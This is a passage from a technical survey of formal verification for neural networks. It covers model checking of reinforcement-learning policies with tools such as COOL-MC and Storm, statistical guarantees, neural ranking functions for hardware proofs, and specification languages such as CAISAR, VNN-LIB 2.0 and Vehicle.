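The researchers tested NNV on a cruise controller, a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons that sets a car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The car is travelling at 30 to 30.5 metres per second, at least 59 metres behind another car, when the car in front suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds, or 50 decisions, the distance between them must stay above 10 metres plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. With a linear model of the two cars, the outcome depended on the starting speed of the car in front. The system was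 safe when that car started at 29 to 30 metres per second, for example, but unsafe when it started below 27.

With a nonlinear model that included a small friction term, the system was unsafe at every starting speed tested. At 30 metres per second, the friction term is 0.09, while the braking command in the same equation is 10. Tran and colleagues found the result surprising and noted that the network had been trained on the linear model. A proof about the loop can therefore depend on details of the environment model that look negligible.

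### From a policy to a Markov chain

Many environments are also unpredictable because wheels slip, motors fail or patients respond differently to the same drug. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), a transition system in which an agent chooses an action in each state and the action determines the probabilities of the next states. A policy is a rule that selects the action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network trained using rewards.

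PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, has a widely used language for describing MDPs. Here is a small example in which state 2 is failure and state 3 is the goal:

```
mdp
module example
  s : [0..3] init 0;
  [go]    s=0  -> 0.9:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [push]  s=1  -> 0.8:(s'=3) + 0.2:(s'=0);
  [creep] s=1  -> 0.5:(s'=3) + 0.5:(s'=0);
  [stop]  s>=2 -> 1:(s'=s);
endmodule
```

The second command means that in state 1 the action "push" leads to the goal with probability 0.8 and back to state 0 with probability 0.2. The agent has a choice only in state 1, between "push" and "creep".

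A network that always selects the same action in the same state removes this choice. What remains is a Markov chain, a system in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next one. If the network selects "push", let f0 and f1 be the probabilities of ever reaching failure from states 0 and 1. Failure is certain in state 2 and impossible from state 3, so

f0 = 0.1 + 0.9·f1
f1 = 0.2·f0.

Substituting f1 gives f0 = 0.1 + 0.18·f0, so f0 = 0.1/0.82, or about 0.122. If the network selects "creep" instead, f1 becomes 0.5·f0 and f0 rises to 0.1/0.55, or about 0.182. A larger chain has one such equation for each state. PRISM or Storm, another probabilistic model checker, can solve these equations numerically, with a small error but without sampling.

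Users write the requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). For example, P≥0.99(¬collision U goal) requires that, with probability at least 0.99, the agent reaches the goal without a collision on the way. A reward can penalise collisions, but it only trades them off against progress and cannot enforce such a limit (Gross, 2026, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*).

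### COOL-MC

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, built a tool that connects trained networks to Storm. It starts in the initial state, runs the network to get an action, and adds only the states to which that action can lead. It repeats this for each new state until there are none left, and then gives the finished chain to Storm. States that the policy never reaches do not enter the model. The table compares the full MDP with the chain for one trained policy in each environment:

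| Environment | MDP states | MDP transitions | Chain states | Chain transitions | Result for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 17 | 152 | 14 | 34 | Falls into the water with probability 0.18 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 | Never runs out of fuel |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 89,506 | 130 | 377 | Never makes the specified loss |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | Collides after 471 steps on average |
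| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 359,797,152 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | Checking failed |

On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, Storm could check the chain for the 10 × 10 grid but ran out of memory with the full MDP. Building the chain took 52 minutes, and checking it took less than four. The chain has only a quarter of the MDP's transitions but almost as many states, because slipping can take the agent nearly anywhere.

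COOL-MC avoids the hardest part of network verification, which is reasoning about the many possible activation patterns, because each state is one concrete input and the tool only has to run the network on it. It therefore works with any network architecture, and the resulting Markov chain reflects the rounding in the program that computes the actions. However, the environment must have few enough states to visit one by one, and the policy must depend only on the current state.

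The tool can also analyse imprecise sensors. Suppose a fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10. COOL-MC then lets the taxi take any action that the network would select at one of these levels. This reintroduces a choice, so the model is an MDP again, and Storm computes the best and worst cases.

The later paper *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) analyses a neural-network policy for treating sepsis in intensive care. The model has 717 states and 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, with probabilities estimated from about 17,000 patient records. According to Storm, the probability of survival under any policy is between 0.633 and 0.8751. The network achieved the maximum. This was likely because it first learned to copy an optimal policy, and a safeguard then replaced any suboptimal action during further training.

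Disconnecting one input at a time and checking the policy again was more useful, because it showed that the network depended mostly on the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. This was the most important input in 93.4% of the states. The network may have learned to continue the previous treatment instead of responding to the patient's condition, a possibility that the perfect survival score did not reveal. The benchmark's designers warn against using the benchmark to guide medical practice.

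### Language models as policies and as Markov chains

COOL-MC's method also works when a large language model selects the actions. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) turn each state into a prompt, extract an action from the answer and fix the random seed so that the same prompt always gets the same answer. They tested five small open models. On the frozen lake, four of them fell into the water with probability 0.96 or higher, compared with 0.18 for a conventionally trained network. The fifth, Mistral, never fell in, but its chain had only four states. The goal is six moves from the start, so this policy, like the taxi at the filling station, meets the safety requirement without completing its task.

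Running a language model for every state is slow. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 took more than four hours for the 17 states of the frozen lake and timed out on the stock market, where a conventional network's chain took a fraction of a second. A year later, Gross had two much stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write the weights of a small policy network directly, so that COOL-MC only had to run the small network. In all 18 runs on three environments, the first valid network achieved the best possible probability.

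One of Gross's further runs shows why a policy's accuracy is a poor substitute for model checking. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) had described in theory how a policy can agree with an expert in every state of the frozen lake except one, where it walks into a hole. In Gross's experiment, a taxi had to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. The first network selected an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states, yet it met the requirement with probability 1 because it never reached the states where its mistakes mattered. After the language model corrected the network using a list of the network's errors, accuracy rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. One round of feedback from Storm repaired the network.

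The check covers only the behavior that the property specifies. Gross took six networks that completed two taxi jobs with probability 1 and checked them on three jobs. Four succeeded, while the other two completed the third job with probability 0. The original property was decided once the second job was done, so checking it did not test later decisions.

In other work, the probabilities come from the network itself. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a probability for each possible token, so text generation is a Markov chain whose states are the texts so far. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) unrolls this chain, drops continuations below a probability threshold, and bounds the resulting error. For example, if the dropped branches have a total probability of 0.03 and the remaining branches where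 a property holds have a total probability of 0.90, the property's true probability lies between 0.90 and 0.93. Spiking networks also have states of their own, since their neurons exchange pulses over time. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) models small groups of these neurons in PRISM and computes, for instance, the probability that a pulse travels along a chain of neurons.

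### Continuous states and predicates

A cart that balances a pole has a real-valued position and speed, so COOL-MC could never visit all of the cart's states. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) groups the states into boxes. Its algorithm, MOSAIC, uses branch and bound to split each box into parts in which the network always selects the same action. If the network pushes the cart left at positions below 0.4 and right otherwise, MOSAIC splits the box from 0 to 1 into two parts. Interval arithmetic then gives the region that each part can reach in one step. The probabilities in the analysis come from a model of faults, such as a motor that ignores a command one time in ten.

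The result is an MDP, although the network leaves no choice of action. The choice is now between the parts of a box, because the box does not record where exactly the cart is. The highest failure probability over all such choices is an upper bound on the true one. MOSAIC computes it for a limited number of steps, k, from

f_k(s) = Σ P(s, s′)·f_{k−1}(s′),

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, f_k is always 1 in a failure state, and f_0 is 0 in every other state. In the earlier example with "push", the probability of failure within three steps is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.118, already close to the long-run value of 0.122. Bacci and Parker applied the method to a cart with a pole and to a pendulum, and used it to identify starting regions in which the failure probability stays below a given threshold.

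Some networks choose their actions at random, with probabilities that vary from state to state. An action may therefore have different probabilities within one box, so Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use mixed integer programming to compute an interval for each action's probability. Suppose the probability of failing directly from state 0 is only known to be between 0.05 and 0.15. The upper bound on the probability of failing within three steps is then 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 × 0.15, or about 0.176. When the intervals are too wide for a useful bound, the method splits the boxes further. Bacci and Parker also replaced boxes with polyhedra whose sides have fixed directions, and an extension of PRISM solves the resulting model. The method verified policies for several standard control problems, but Gross, Jansen and colleagues point out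 that the mixed integer encoding limits which architectures it can handle.

Policy predicate abstraction, developed by Marcel Vinzent, Jörg Hoffmann and colleagues, groups states by simple conditions called predicates. For a taxi, the single predicate "fuel ≥ 4" gives two abstract states. The abstraction has a step from abstract state A to abstract state B if, in some concrete state in A, the network selects an action that leads into B. Checking for such a concrete state requires reasoning about only a single pass through the network, so an SMT solver or a network verifier can do it. If no path in the abstraction leads from an initial state to an unsafe one, the policy is safe.

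Suppose the taxi is always at a filling station when its fuel drops to 3, and the network always refuels there. The abstract state "fuel < 4" also contains states with one unit of fuel, from which the next move empties the tank, so the abstraction allows a failure that never happens. The counterexample-guided refinement described earlier removes this failure by adding the predicate "fuel ≥ 3", which separates fuel level 3 from the lower levels that the taxi never reaches. The software model checker queries the network verifier once for each possible abstract step.

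### Statistical model checking

If the chain is too large to build, a tool can simulate it instead. Timo Gros and colleagues developed deep statistical model checking, which runs the network in a model of the environment many times and counts how often the property holds. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) reports that they tested it on a simplified version of Racetrack, a driving problem in which a car has to reach the goal quickly without hitting a wall. The method treats the network as a black box, but it still needs a formal model of the environment that a computer can run.

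The number of runs depends on the accuracy required. If p is the true probability and the runs are independent, the observed frequency differs from p by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the number of runs is at least

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. The formula does not depend on the size of the state space, so a network with a billion reachable states needs no more runs than the four-state example. However, reducing ε to 0.001 raises the number of runs to about 1.84 million.

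A statistical guarantee can be wrong with probability δ, and it provides little information about rare events. A policy that fails once in 100,000 runs has about an 83% chance of showing no failure in 18,445 runs. The estimate also applies only to the starting states and probabilities in the model, and an adversary searching for a bad input does not sample from that distribution. Every simulation has to stop, so it cannot directly show that something never happens.

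Network verifiers have begun to offer similar guarantees for networks that are too large for a proof. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of NNV, which can estimate the set of possible outputs from samples. In a test on TinyYOLO, an object-detection network, NNV used 9,230 samples for each of three properties and reported that all three held, taking about two minutes per property. NNV guarantees, with at least 99.9% confidence over the choice of samples, that a new input from the same distribution has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the estimated set. Tumlin and colleagues state that the set may omit the outputs of some inputs. A sound verifier therefore cannot call a property proved on this basis, but NNV reports "UNSAT" both for this result and for a real proof.

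### Networks that prove hardware correct

Giacobbe and colleagues reversed the usual roles and used a neural network to prove that a hardware design is correct. Their method first translates the negated property into an automaton, a small transition system that runs alongside the hardware. An execution violates the property exactly when the automaton can follow it while visiting marked states infinitely often.

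To rule this out, the method looks for a ranking function V, which assigns a number to each combination of hardware state and automaton state. The number must never increase, and it must decrease by at least 1 at every step from a marked state. Since V takes whole-number values and has a minimum, it can decrease only finitely many times. No execution can then visit marked states infinitely often, so the property holds. Programmers have long used ranking functions to prove that loops terminate.

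One of their examples is a buffer that fills from 0 to 7 packets, empties again and repeats this for ever. Part of the property is that the buffer is full infinitely often. A suitable rank is the number of steps until the buffer is next full, plus one:

| Packets | 0, filling | 3, filling | 6, filling | 7 (full) | 6, emptying | 1, emptying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 9 |

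The rank jumps from 1 to 14 when the buffer starts to empty. This does not invalidate the proof, because the automaton accepts executions in which the buffer eventually stops becoming full, and it has no step from a marked state while the buffer is full. While the buffer is not full, the rank falls at every step, which cannot continue forever.

A small network learns V from random simulations of the hardware. For a step from (r, q) to (r′, q′), where r is the content of the registers and q the state of the automaton, the training minimises

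ReLU(V(r′, q′) − V(r, q) + ε·m(q)),

with m(q) = 1 for marked states and 0 for all others. The result is zero when the step satisfies the condition, with ε as a safety margin. Good results on simulated steps do not amount to a proof, so the method next rounds the network's weights to whole numbers and asks an SMT solver for any possible step that breaks the rules. If the solver finds one, the step joins the training data and training resumes. If none exists, the property holds for executions of any length, although the solver only ever looked at a single step.

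Rounding does not weaken this proof because the rounded network is itself the ranking function, and it need not behave exactly like the network before rounding. The proof also does not depend on how training went, because the solver checks the finished function.

The researchers compared their prototype with other tools on 194 tasks from ten hardware designs, with a limit of five hours per task:

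| Tool | Tasks completed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neural model checking | 180 | 93% |
| Leading commercial tool | 156 | 80% |
| nuXmv | 117 | 60% |
| ABC | 57 | 29% |

A second commercial tool completed none of the tasks. The prototype had hidden layers of only 8 and 5 neurons, and it needed to retrain after a failed check in only four tasks. Checking took longer than training in 97% of the tasks. Training could use all the processor's cores, while nuXmv used one, so the running-time comparison slightly favours the new method.

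The advantage also depends on the type of design. Many of the tasks involve counters and other arithmetic, which suit a numerical rank. On a transmitter with almost no arithmetic, the other tools finished within a second, while the prototype took minutes. On a video controller, training never reached zero error, and the prototype completed none of the ten tasks, although the leading commercial tool completed all of them. When training fails, the method does not establish whether the hardware is correct.

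## Stating the property: deductive platforms and specification languages

The verifiers and model checkers described so far require someone to translate the property into the tool's input format first. If the translation contains a mistake, even a sound verifier will prove the wrong formula. Software engineers reduce this risk with deductive platforms, in which they write requirements in a readable language and a program translates them. Researchers have extended one such platform, Why3, to neural networks.

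### Proof obligations in Why3

Filliâtre and Paskevich, in *Why3*, describe a platform from Inria and the Université Paris-Saclay with its own language, WhyML, for both programs and their requirements. The loop from the beginning of this report, which adds 2 to x until x reaches n, looks like this in WhyML (without the library imports):

```
let count (n: int) : int
  requires { 0 <= n <= 10 }
  ensures  { result <= 10 }
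= let ref x = 0 in
  while x < n do
    invariant { mod x 2 = 0 /\ x <= n + 1 }
    variant   { n - x }
    x <- x + 2
  done;
  x
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the `ensures` line the postcondition. The `variant` is a number that must fall on every pass, which guarantees that the loop ends.

Why3 turns these annotations into proof obligations, which are logical formulas that together imply that the program meets its requirements. To find them, it works backwards through the code. For x to be even after the step x ← x + 2, for example, x + 2 must be even before it. The loop produces four obligations:

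1. If n is from 0 to 10, then 0 is even and 0 ≤ n + 1.
2. If x is even, x ≤ n + 1 and x < n, then x + 2 is even and x + 2 ≤ n + 1.
3. If x is even, x ≤ n + 1, x ≥ n and n ≤ 10, then x ≤ 10.
4. If x < n, then n − x is positive and gets smaller when x grows by 2.

Why3 leaves the proofs to external provers. If a prover lacks a feature of WhyML, Why3 first rewrites the formula without that feature. The Why3 website lists 17 automatic provers, including the SMT solvers Z3 and cvc5, and a user can try another when one fails. Frama-C (for C), SPARK (for Ada) and Creusot (for Rust) all use Why3 for deductive proofs, so their developers do not each have to write a translation for every prover.

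A feed-forward network runs for a fixed number of steps, so verifying it doesn't require a loop invariant. This removes the hardest part of deductive proof, but it also leaves little use for Why3's method of generating proof obligations. The parts of Why3 worth reusing are its language and its connection to many provers.

Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022) report in *CAISAR* that they had also tried EVA, Frama-C's abstract interpreter, on neural networks. EVA did not scale, and a simple Python analyser written for networks soon outperformed it. The team concluded that networks needed a dedicated platform, and built one on Why3.

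### Models and vectors in CAISAR

Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, describe the current version of this platform, which CEA List maintains. It adds a `model` type to WhyML for a trained network and a `vector` type for the network's inputs and outputs. The function `read_model` loads a network from a file, and `nn @@ x` applies the network nn to the vector x. Another function loads a dataset, so that a user can require robustness around every image in it. In slightly simplified notation, the property of the small network is:

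```
goal bounded:
  let nn = read_model "small.onnx" in
  forall x. has_length x 2 ->
    (forall i. 0 <= i < 2 -> -1.0 <= x[i] <= 1.0) ->
    (nn @@ x)[0] <= 2.5
```

CAISAR first evaluates everything it can compute in advance. It loads the file, replaces the vector with two separate variables, and expands the inner "forall" into one condition per entry:

−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 ∧ −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 ⟹ y ≤ 2.5.

This step requires a known vector length. Why3's transformations then adapt the formula to the chosen tool. For instance, Marabou searches for counterexamples, so CAISAR negates the property before passing it on. Finally, Why3 runs the tool and collects the answer.

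CAISAR represents the network in a separate format, the Neural Intermediate Representation (NIR). Like ONNX, NIR is a graph of operations, and each node also records the sizes of its inputs and outputs. NIR covers some of ONNX's 193 operators. CAISAR can export the graph as an ONNX file for a network verifier or as a logical formula for a general SMT solver. It supports nine tools, including α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou, nnenum and Z3.

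### Writing the specification into the network

Most network verifiers accept only a property of one network, with conditions on its inputs and outputs. Alberti and colleagues use an example that does not fit this form. The network nn1 has one input, nn2 has two, and each has one output. A formula H limits the values of x0, x1 and ε, and the property is

H(x0, x1, ε) ⟹ nn2(nn1(x1), x1 + ε) + nn1(x0) > 0.

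The property involves two networks, uses nn1 twice, feeds the output of one network into the other, and does arithmetic on an input. CAISAR moves all of this into a new network, nn3:

1. It creates a graph whose input is the vector (x0, x1, ε) and adds three nodes that each extract one entry.
2. It adds a node that computes x1 + ε.
3. It inserts a copy of nn1 and connects x1 to it.
4. It joins the output of that copy and x1 + ε into a vector of length two, and connects this vector to a copy of nn2.
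5. It inserts another copy of nn1 and connects x0 to it.
6. It adds a node that sums the outputs of nn2 and of the copy from step 5.

The property is now

H(x0, x1, ε) ⟹ nn3(x0, x1, ε) > 0,

which any verifier that supports the added operations can read. If nn1(x) is ReLU(x) and nn2(a, b) is ReLU(b − a), for example, nn3 is the ordinary ReLU network ReLU(x1 + ε − ReLU(x1)) + ReLU(x0).

CAISAR has to edit the graph because the input language of network verifiers has no way to combine functions. This edit would be unnecessary in C, where a harness can call two functions and add their results.

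The method works for any expression with an ONNX equivalent, but CAISAR restricts it to simple arithmetic. ONNX has an "if" operator, for instance, but few verifiers support it. CAISAR also does not directly support properties that alternate "for every" and "there exists", such as "for every position there is a speed at which the network advises a turn".

### ACAS Xu in physical units

Networks train best on inputs of similar size, so engineers normalise the data before training. For ACAS Xu, this means subtracting a typical value from each distance, angle or speed and dividing by the size of its range. A similar calculation converts the network's outputs back into the original scores. The published form of property 1 uses the original units:

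distance ≥ 55,947.691 feet, own speed ≥ 1,145 and intruder speed ≤ 60 feet per second ⟹ score for "clear of conflict" ≤ 1,500.

The verifier, however, receives a property over normalised numbers. According to the conversion that Alberti and colleagues give, an output o stands for a score of about 373.950·o + 7.519. The limit of 1,500 therefore becomes

(1,500 − 7.519)/373.950 ≈ 3.991.

If someone forgot to subtract 7.519, the limit would be about 4.011, which allows scores up to 1,507.5. A verifier could not detect the mistake, because both limits are valid numbers. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "embedding gap" for the difference between the property stated in the problem's terms and the property the verifier checks.

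The gap is wider when an input is categorical. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input, which the network receives as 0 or 1. The usual precondition, 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, also allows meaningless values such as 0.97, so a verifier may report a counterexample that could never occur. The exact condition, x = 0 or x = 1, adds a case split, and ten such inputs give up to 1,024 combinations.

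With CAISAR, the user writes the normalisation in the specification and states the property in feet and feet per second. CAISAR adds the normalisation to the network as extra nodes, by the same method that produced nn3. An aircraft expert can then check the property without knowing how the network represents its data. The conversion constants still have to be right, but they appear in the specification, where someone can compare them with those in the deployed system.

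### CAISAR's results

Alberti and colleagues checked each of the ten ACAS Xu properties on one network, both in normalised form and in physical units. The table gives the number of answers, with the number of wrong ones in brackets. Maraboupy is Marabou's Python interface.

| Verifier | Normalised | Physical units | Main reason for missing answers in physical units |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 10 | 7 | Crashes while reading the file |
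| PyRAT | 6 | 2 | Timeouts |
| Marabou | 7 | 0 | No support for the node that joins values into a vector |
| Maraboupy | 7 (1) | 0 (4) | Timeouts |

PyRAT timed out on eight of the ten properties in physical units, including four on which it had also timed out in the normalised version. CAISAR splits the input into single numbers and adds separate nodes for each. These extra nodes account for the other four timeouts, because network verifiers work best on large arrays. nnenum took at most 9 seconds on the seven properties it could answer in physical units, compared with at most 6 in the normalised version.

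The extra nodes are not a mathematical necessity. Normalisation is an affine function, like the first layer of the network, so a compiler could merge the two. If the layer computes W·z + b and the normalised input is z = (x − m)/r, the merged layer computes

(W/r)·x + (b − W·m/r).

The new network would be no larger than the original, although the merged weights would round differently.

Maraboupy's errors are more serious. It reported counterexamples to four properties in physical units, all of which nnenum proved. For one of them, property 10, it also gave a false counterexample to the normalised version, which Marabou itself proved. The cause is unclear. Alberti and colleagues point out that CAISAR writes its specifications in 64-bit numbers while the networks use 32 bits, and they told the developers about a discrepancy between Marabou and its Python interface. CAISAR makes such contradictions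 easy to find because it can send one specification to several tools. Running the network on each counterexample would help to resolve them.

CAISAR also handles support vector machines, older classifiers that compare an input with selected training examples. To choose between two classes, the classifier adds up weighted similarities to the examples of each class, subtracts one sum from the other, adds a constant and checks the sign. With ten classes, it makes this comparison for each of the 45 pairs and picks the class that wins most often. These steps are mostly multiplications, additions and sign tests, so CAISAR can write the classifier as a graph and pass it to PyRAT.

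On ten robustness properties of a digit classifier, PyRAT gave the same verdicts as SAVer, a tool made for support vector machines, but took 19 to 22 seconds per property, compared with 35 to 53 milliseconds for SAVer. However, SAVer can only check robustness, and its developers no longer seem to work on it.

The experiments with two networks were inconclusive. One property required that, when two networks run in sequence, a change of up to 0.01 in the first network's input not alter the class the second selects. Nnenum and PyRAT timed out after an hour. Maraboupy reported the property as false, but this is weak evidence given its other errors. Another property required the outputs of two networks to differ by at most 0.125 for all inputs between 0 and 1, and every verifier timed out.

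Comparing networks is difficult even when they are identical. In the zonotope analysis of the small network, the output was y = ε1 + 1 + 0.5·ε3 + 0.5·ε4, where the last two noise symbols came from the ReLUs. A copy of the network with the same inputs gets new symbols for its own ReLUs, so its output is y′ = ε1 + 1 + 0.5·ε5 + 0.5·ε6. The difference is

y − y′ = 0.5·(ε3 + ε4 − ε5 − ε6),

which can range from −2 to 2, although the true difference is always 0. The graph contains no information that the ReLUs come in matching pairs. The analyser therefore has to split cases to prove something that is obvious to the person who wrote the specification.

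### What VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express

CAISAR's graph editing works around the limits of VNN-LIB 1.0, the property language that network verifiers shared. A VNN-LIB file lists conditions on variables, whose names begin with X for the network's inputs and Y for its outputs. The file describes a counterexample, so the user has to negate the property by hand. For the property y ≤ 2.5, the file would contain the line `(assert (> Y_0 2.5))`.

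The language can refer to only one network, with one input array and one output array, and cannot refer to the neurons in between. To compare two networks, users had to merge them into one ONNX file, which CAISAR does automatically. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not the one that will run in practice, and that merging prevents a solver from sharing bounds between copies of the same network.

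VNN-LIB also has no arrays, only individual numbers, so a specification can become so long that few people would spot a wrong sign in it. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness property for a network with 792 inputs and ten classes that takes one line in mathematical notation but a couple of thousand in VNN-LIB.

The definition of VNN-LIB was incomplete. It had no formal grammar, so developers wrote their own parsers and ended up with incompatible dialects. It also had no number types, so it was unclear whether a proof was about real or floating-point numbers. Without a mathematical definition of what a file means, nobody could prove that a tool reads or writes VNN-LIB correctly.

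### VNN-LIB 2.0

Roy and colleagues published the foundations of version 2.0 in 2026. A file now declares its networks right after the version number, with a name, a number type and a size for every input and output. The following query, which omits the version number, checks whether raising x1 can lower the output of the small network.

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))

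(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input A float32 [2])
  (declare-output B float32 [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= A[0] 1.0)))
(assert (<= X[0] A[0]))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (== X[1] A[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] B[0]))
```

Here A has the same second entry as X and a first entry at least as large. The last line requires the output to be lower for A than for X. The correct answer is "unsatisfiable", because neither ReLU's output decreases as x1 increases and rounding never reverses the order of two numbers.

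The line `(equal-to f)` means that f and g are the same file. For networks with the same graph but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining, a user can write `isomorphic-to` instead. The two networks may also use different number types, as when one is a quantised version of the other. These declarations keep the information about matching ReLUs that a merged graph loses. Roy and colleagues expect this information to make solvers much faster, but they report no measurements. Another declaration, `declare-hidden`, names a value inside the network so that a property can refer to it.

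The type checker rejects a file that reads outside an array or compares numbers of different types. The type `real` lets the solver treat the network as a function over the real numbers, and a user who chooses it accepts that the result may not hold for the running program. For example, a query for a case where SoftSign decreases has no solution with `real` but has one with `float32`. Both answers are correct, and under version 1.0 nobody could have told which one the user wanted.

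A query's meaning was harder to define than its grammar, because the meaning depends on what the ONNX file computes. As of 2026, ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group has been developing one for part of the format since 2024 but has not announced a release date. The format itself also changes with every ONNX release.

Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to an abstract interface, which they call a network theory. A network theory has to supply the available number types, the arithmetic on them, and a function that maps a network file and the name of one of its values to the mathematical function that computes this value. Given these, the meaning of a query is

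there are inputs X such that every assertion is true in Δ(N, M, X),

where N is the list of declared networks, M the files that go with them, and Δ(N, M, X) the table of values obtained by running every network on X. When ONNX changes, only the network theory has to change. Replacing all number types by the real numbers gives the theory for `real` queries.

The meaning of a VNN-LIB query over ONNX is complete only when someone supplies a theory for that version of ONNX, just as a generic sorting routine can run only when someone supplies a comparison for the type being sorted. Without that theory, two solvers can implement every rule of VNN-LIB 2.0 the same way and still define convolution differently.

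Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a program that checks definitions and proofs written by people (a proof assistant). This ensures that the grammar, types and semantics fit together, and others can build on it to prove a solver or translator correct. The Agda version does not show that any existing solver follows the standard.

Adoption of version 2.0 has been quick. In Ladner and colleagues' report on VNN-COMP 2026, all 24 regular-track benchmarks were available in both versions 1.0 and 2.0. Four of the six extended-track benchmarks, with 50 properties each, existed only in version 2.0. One of these four compared ACAS Xu networks that had the same structure, and another checked whether ACAS Xu networks were monotonic. Tools could handle most of the new files and fell back on version 1.0 for features they did not support.

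Only six of the 13 tools scored in the extended track. CORA entered only the two ACAS Xu benchmarks and scored 158 of 200 points. Scores are relative to the best tool, so they do not show how many properties each tool solved. PyRAT's developers said its zonotopes suited the new properties because zonotopes track relations between inputs and networks. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

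### Vehicle and proofs about the whole program

VNN-LIB 2.0 still describes only the networks, but proving that a car stays on the road also requires reasoning about the car. Vehicle, a language by Daggitt and colleagues, connects proofs about a network with proofs about the system that uses it.

The example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. At each time step the wind speed changes by at most 1, and a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. A network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and changes the car's sideways velocity by c(x, y). The car must never leave the road.

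Daggitt and colleagues divide such a problem into three lemmas:

1. If a controller satisfies a certain property in physical units, the whole system is safe.
2. If a network satisfies a certain property over normalised numbers, then the network together with its normalisation satisfies the property in lemma 1.
3. The trained network satisfies the property over normalised numbers.

For the car, the property in lemma 1 is

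|x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25 ⟹ |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

The number 1.25 comes from the motion of the car. If neither the wind nor the steering changed, the car would move sideways by the same distance in every step. With p_t as the position at step t and d as the latest change in the wind,

p_{t+2} = 2·p_{t+1} − p_t + c(x, y) + d.

The readings x and y differ from p_{t+1} and p_t by the sensor errors, e_{t+1} and e_t, so

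p_{t+2} = (c(x, y) + 2x − y) − 2·e_{t+1} + e_t + d.

The bracket is less than 1.25 in absolute value, the error terms add at most 0.5 and 0.25, and the wind adds at most 1. The total is less than 3, half the width of the road. The next reading is below 3.25, so the argument applies again at the following step. Daggitt and colleagues proved this lemma in Agda by induction over the sequence of wind changes and sensor errors, without any reference to neural networks.

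Proof assistants are good at such arguments but not at proving lemma 3. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network verified entirely inside a proof assistant at the time had a few hundred neurons, while network verifiers can handle some networks with millions. Vehicle therefore sends lemma 3 to Marabou and returns the result to Agda.

The user writes the controller property once, in metres, together with the normalisation (x + 4)/8. CAISAR would add the normalisation to the network, but Vehicle changes the property and leaves the network as it is. It solves for the physical quantities and substitutes them. A normalised reading x0 stands for 8·x0 − 4 metres, so the limits −3.25 and 3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. With x1 as the normalised previous reading and y0 as the network's output, the condition becomes

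2.75 < y0 + 16·x0 − 8·x1 < 5.25.

Marabou receives two queries, one for each way of violating this condition. If it finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres.

Agda re-checks a proof several times a minute while someone is editing it, and Marabou cannot run each time, so Vehicle stores Marabou's result with a hash (a short fingerprint) of the network file. When Agda re-checks the proof, Vehicle only compares the stored hash with the current file's hash. If someone has retrained the network since then, the hashes differ and the proof fails.

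Vehicle can also turn the same specification into a training penalty that measures how far the network is from satisfying the property. Training with this penalty makes verification more likely to succeed, but does not guarantee it. Using a single specification also means that nobody has to write the property separately for the training library, the verifier and the proof assistant, and keep the versions consistent.

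Agda accepts Vehicle's result that the network satisfies the property without checking it, and Vehicle does the same with Marabou's result. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the translations to Marabou and to the training penalty are sound, but they did not prove this for the translation to Agda. Vehicle also assumes that the network computes with real numbers. It can only verify what Marabou can, which excludes non-linear conditions and properties that alternate "for every" and "there exists". The researchers call the car a toy example. A real one would have more complicated physics and goals besides staying on the road.

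### Language or speed

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that network verification is now a programming language problem, and that researchers have concentrated on fast algorithms and treated language design as secondary. They list five things a verification system should have: a rigorous semantics, a way to bridge the embedding gap, a link to the code that runs, proof certificates (evidence that a separate program can check), and support for training. No tool they examined had all five, and they credited α,β-CROWN, the leading tool at VNN-COMP, with none. Several members of the group develop solvers themselves, including Marabou, PyRAT and ESBMC, so language designers are not the only ones who hold this view.

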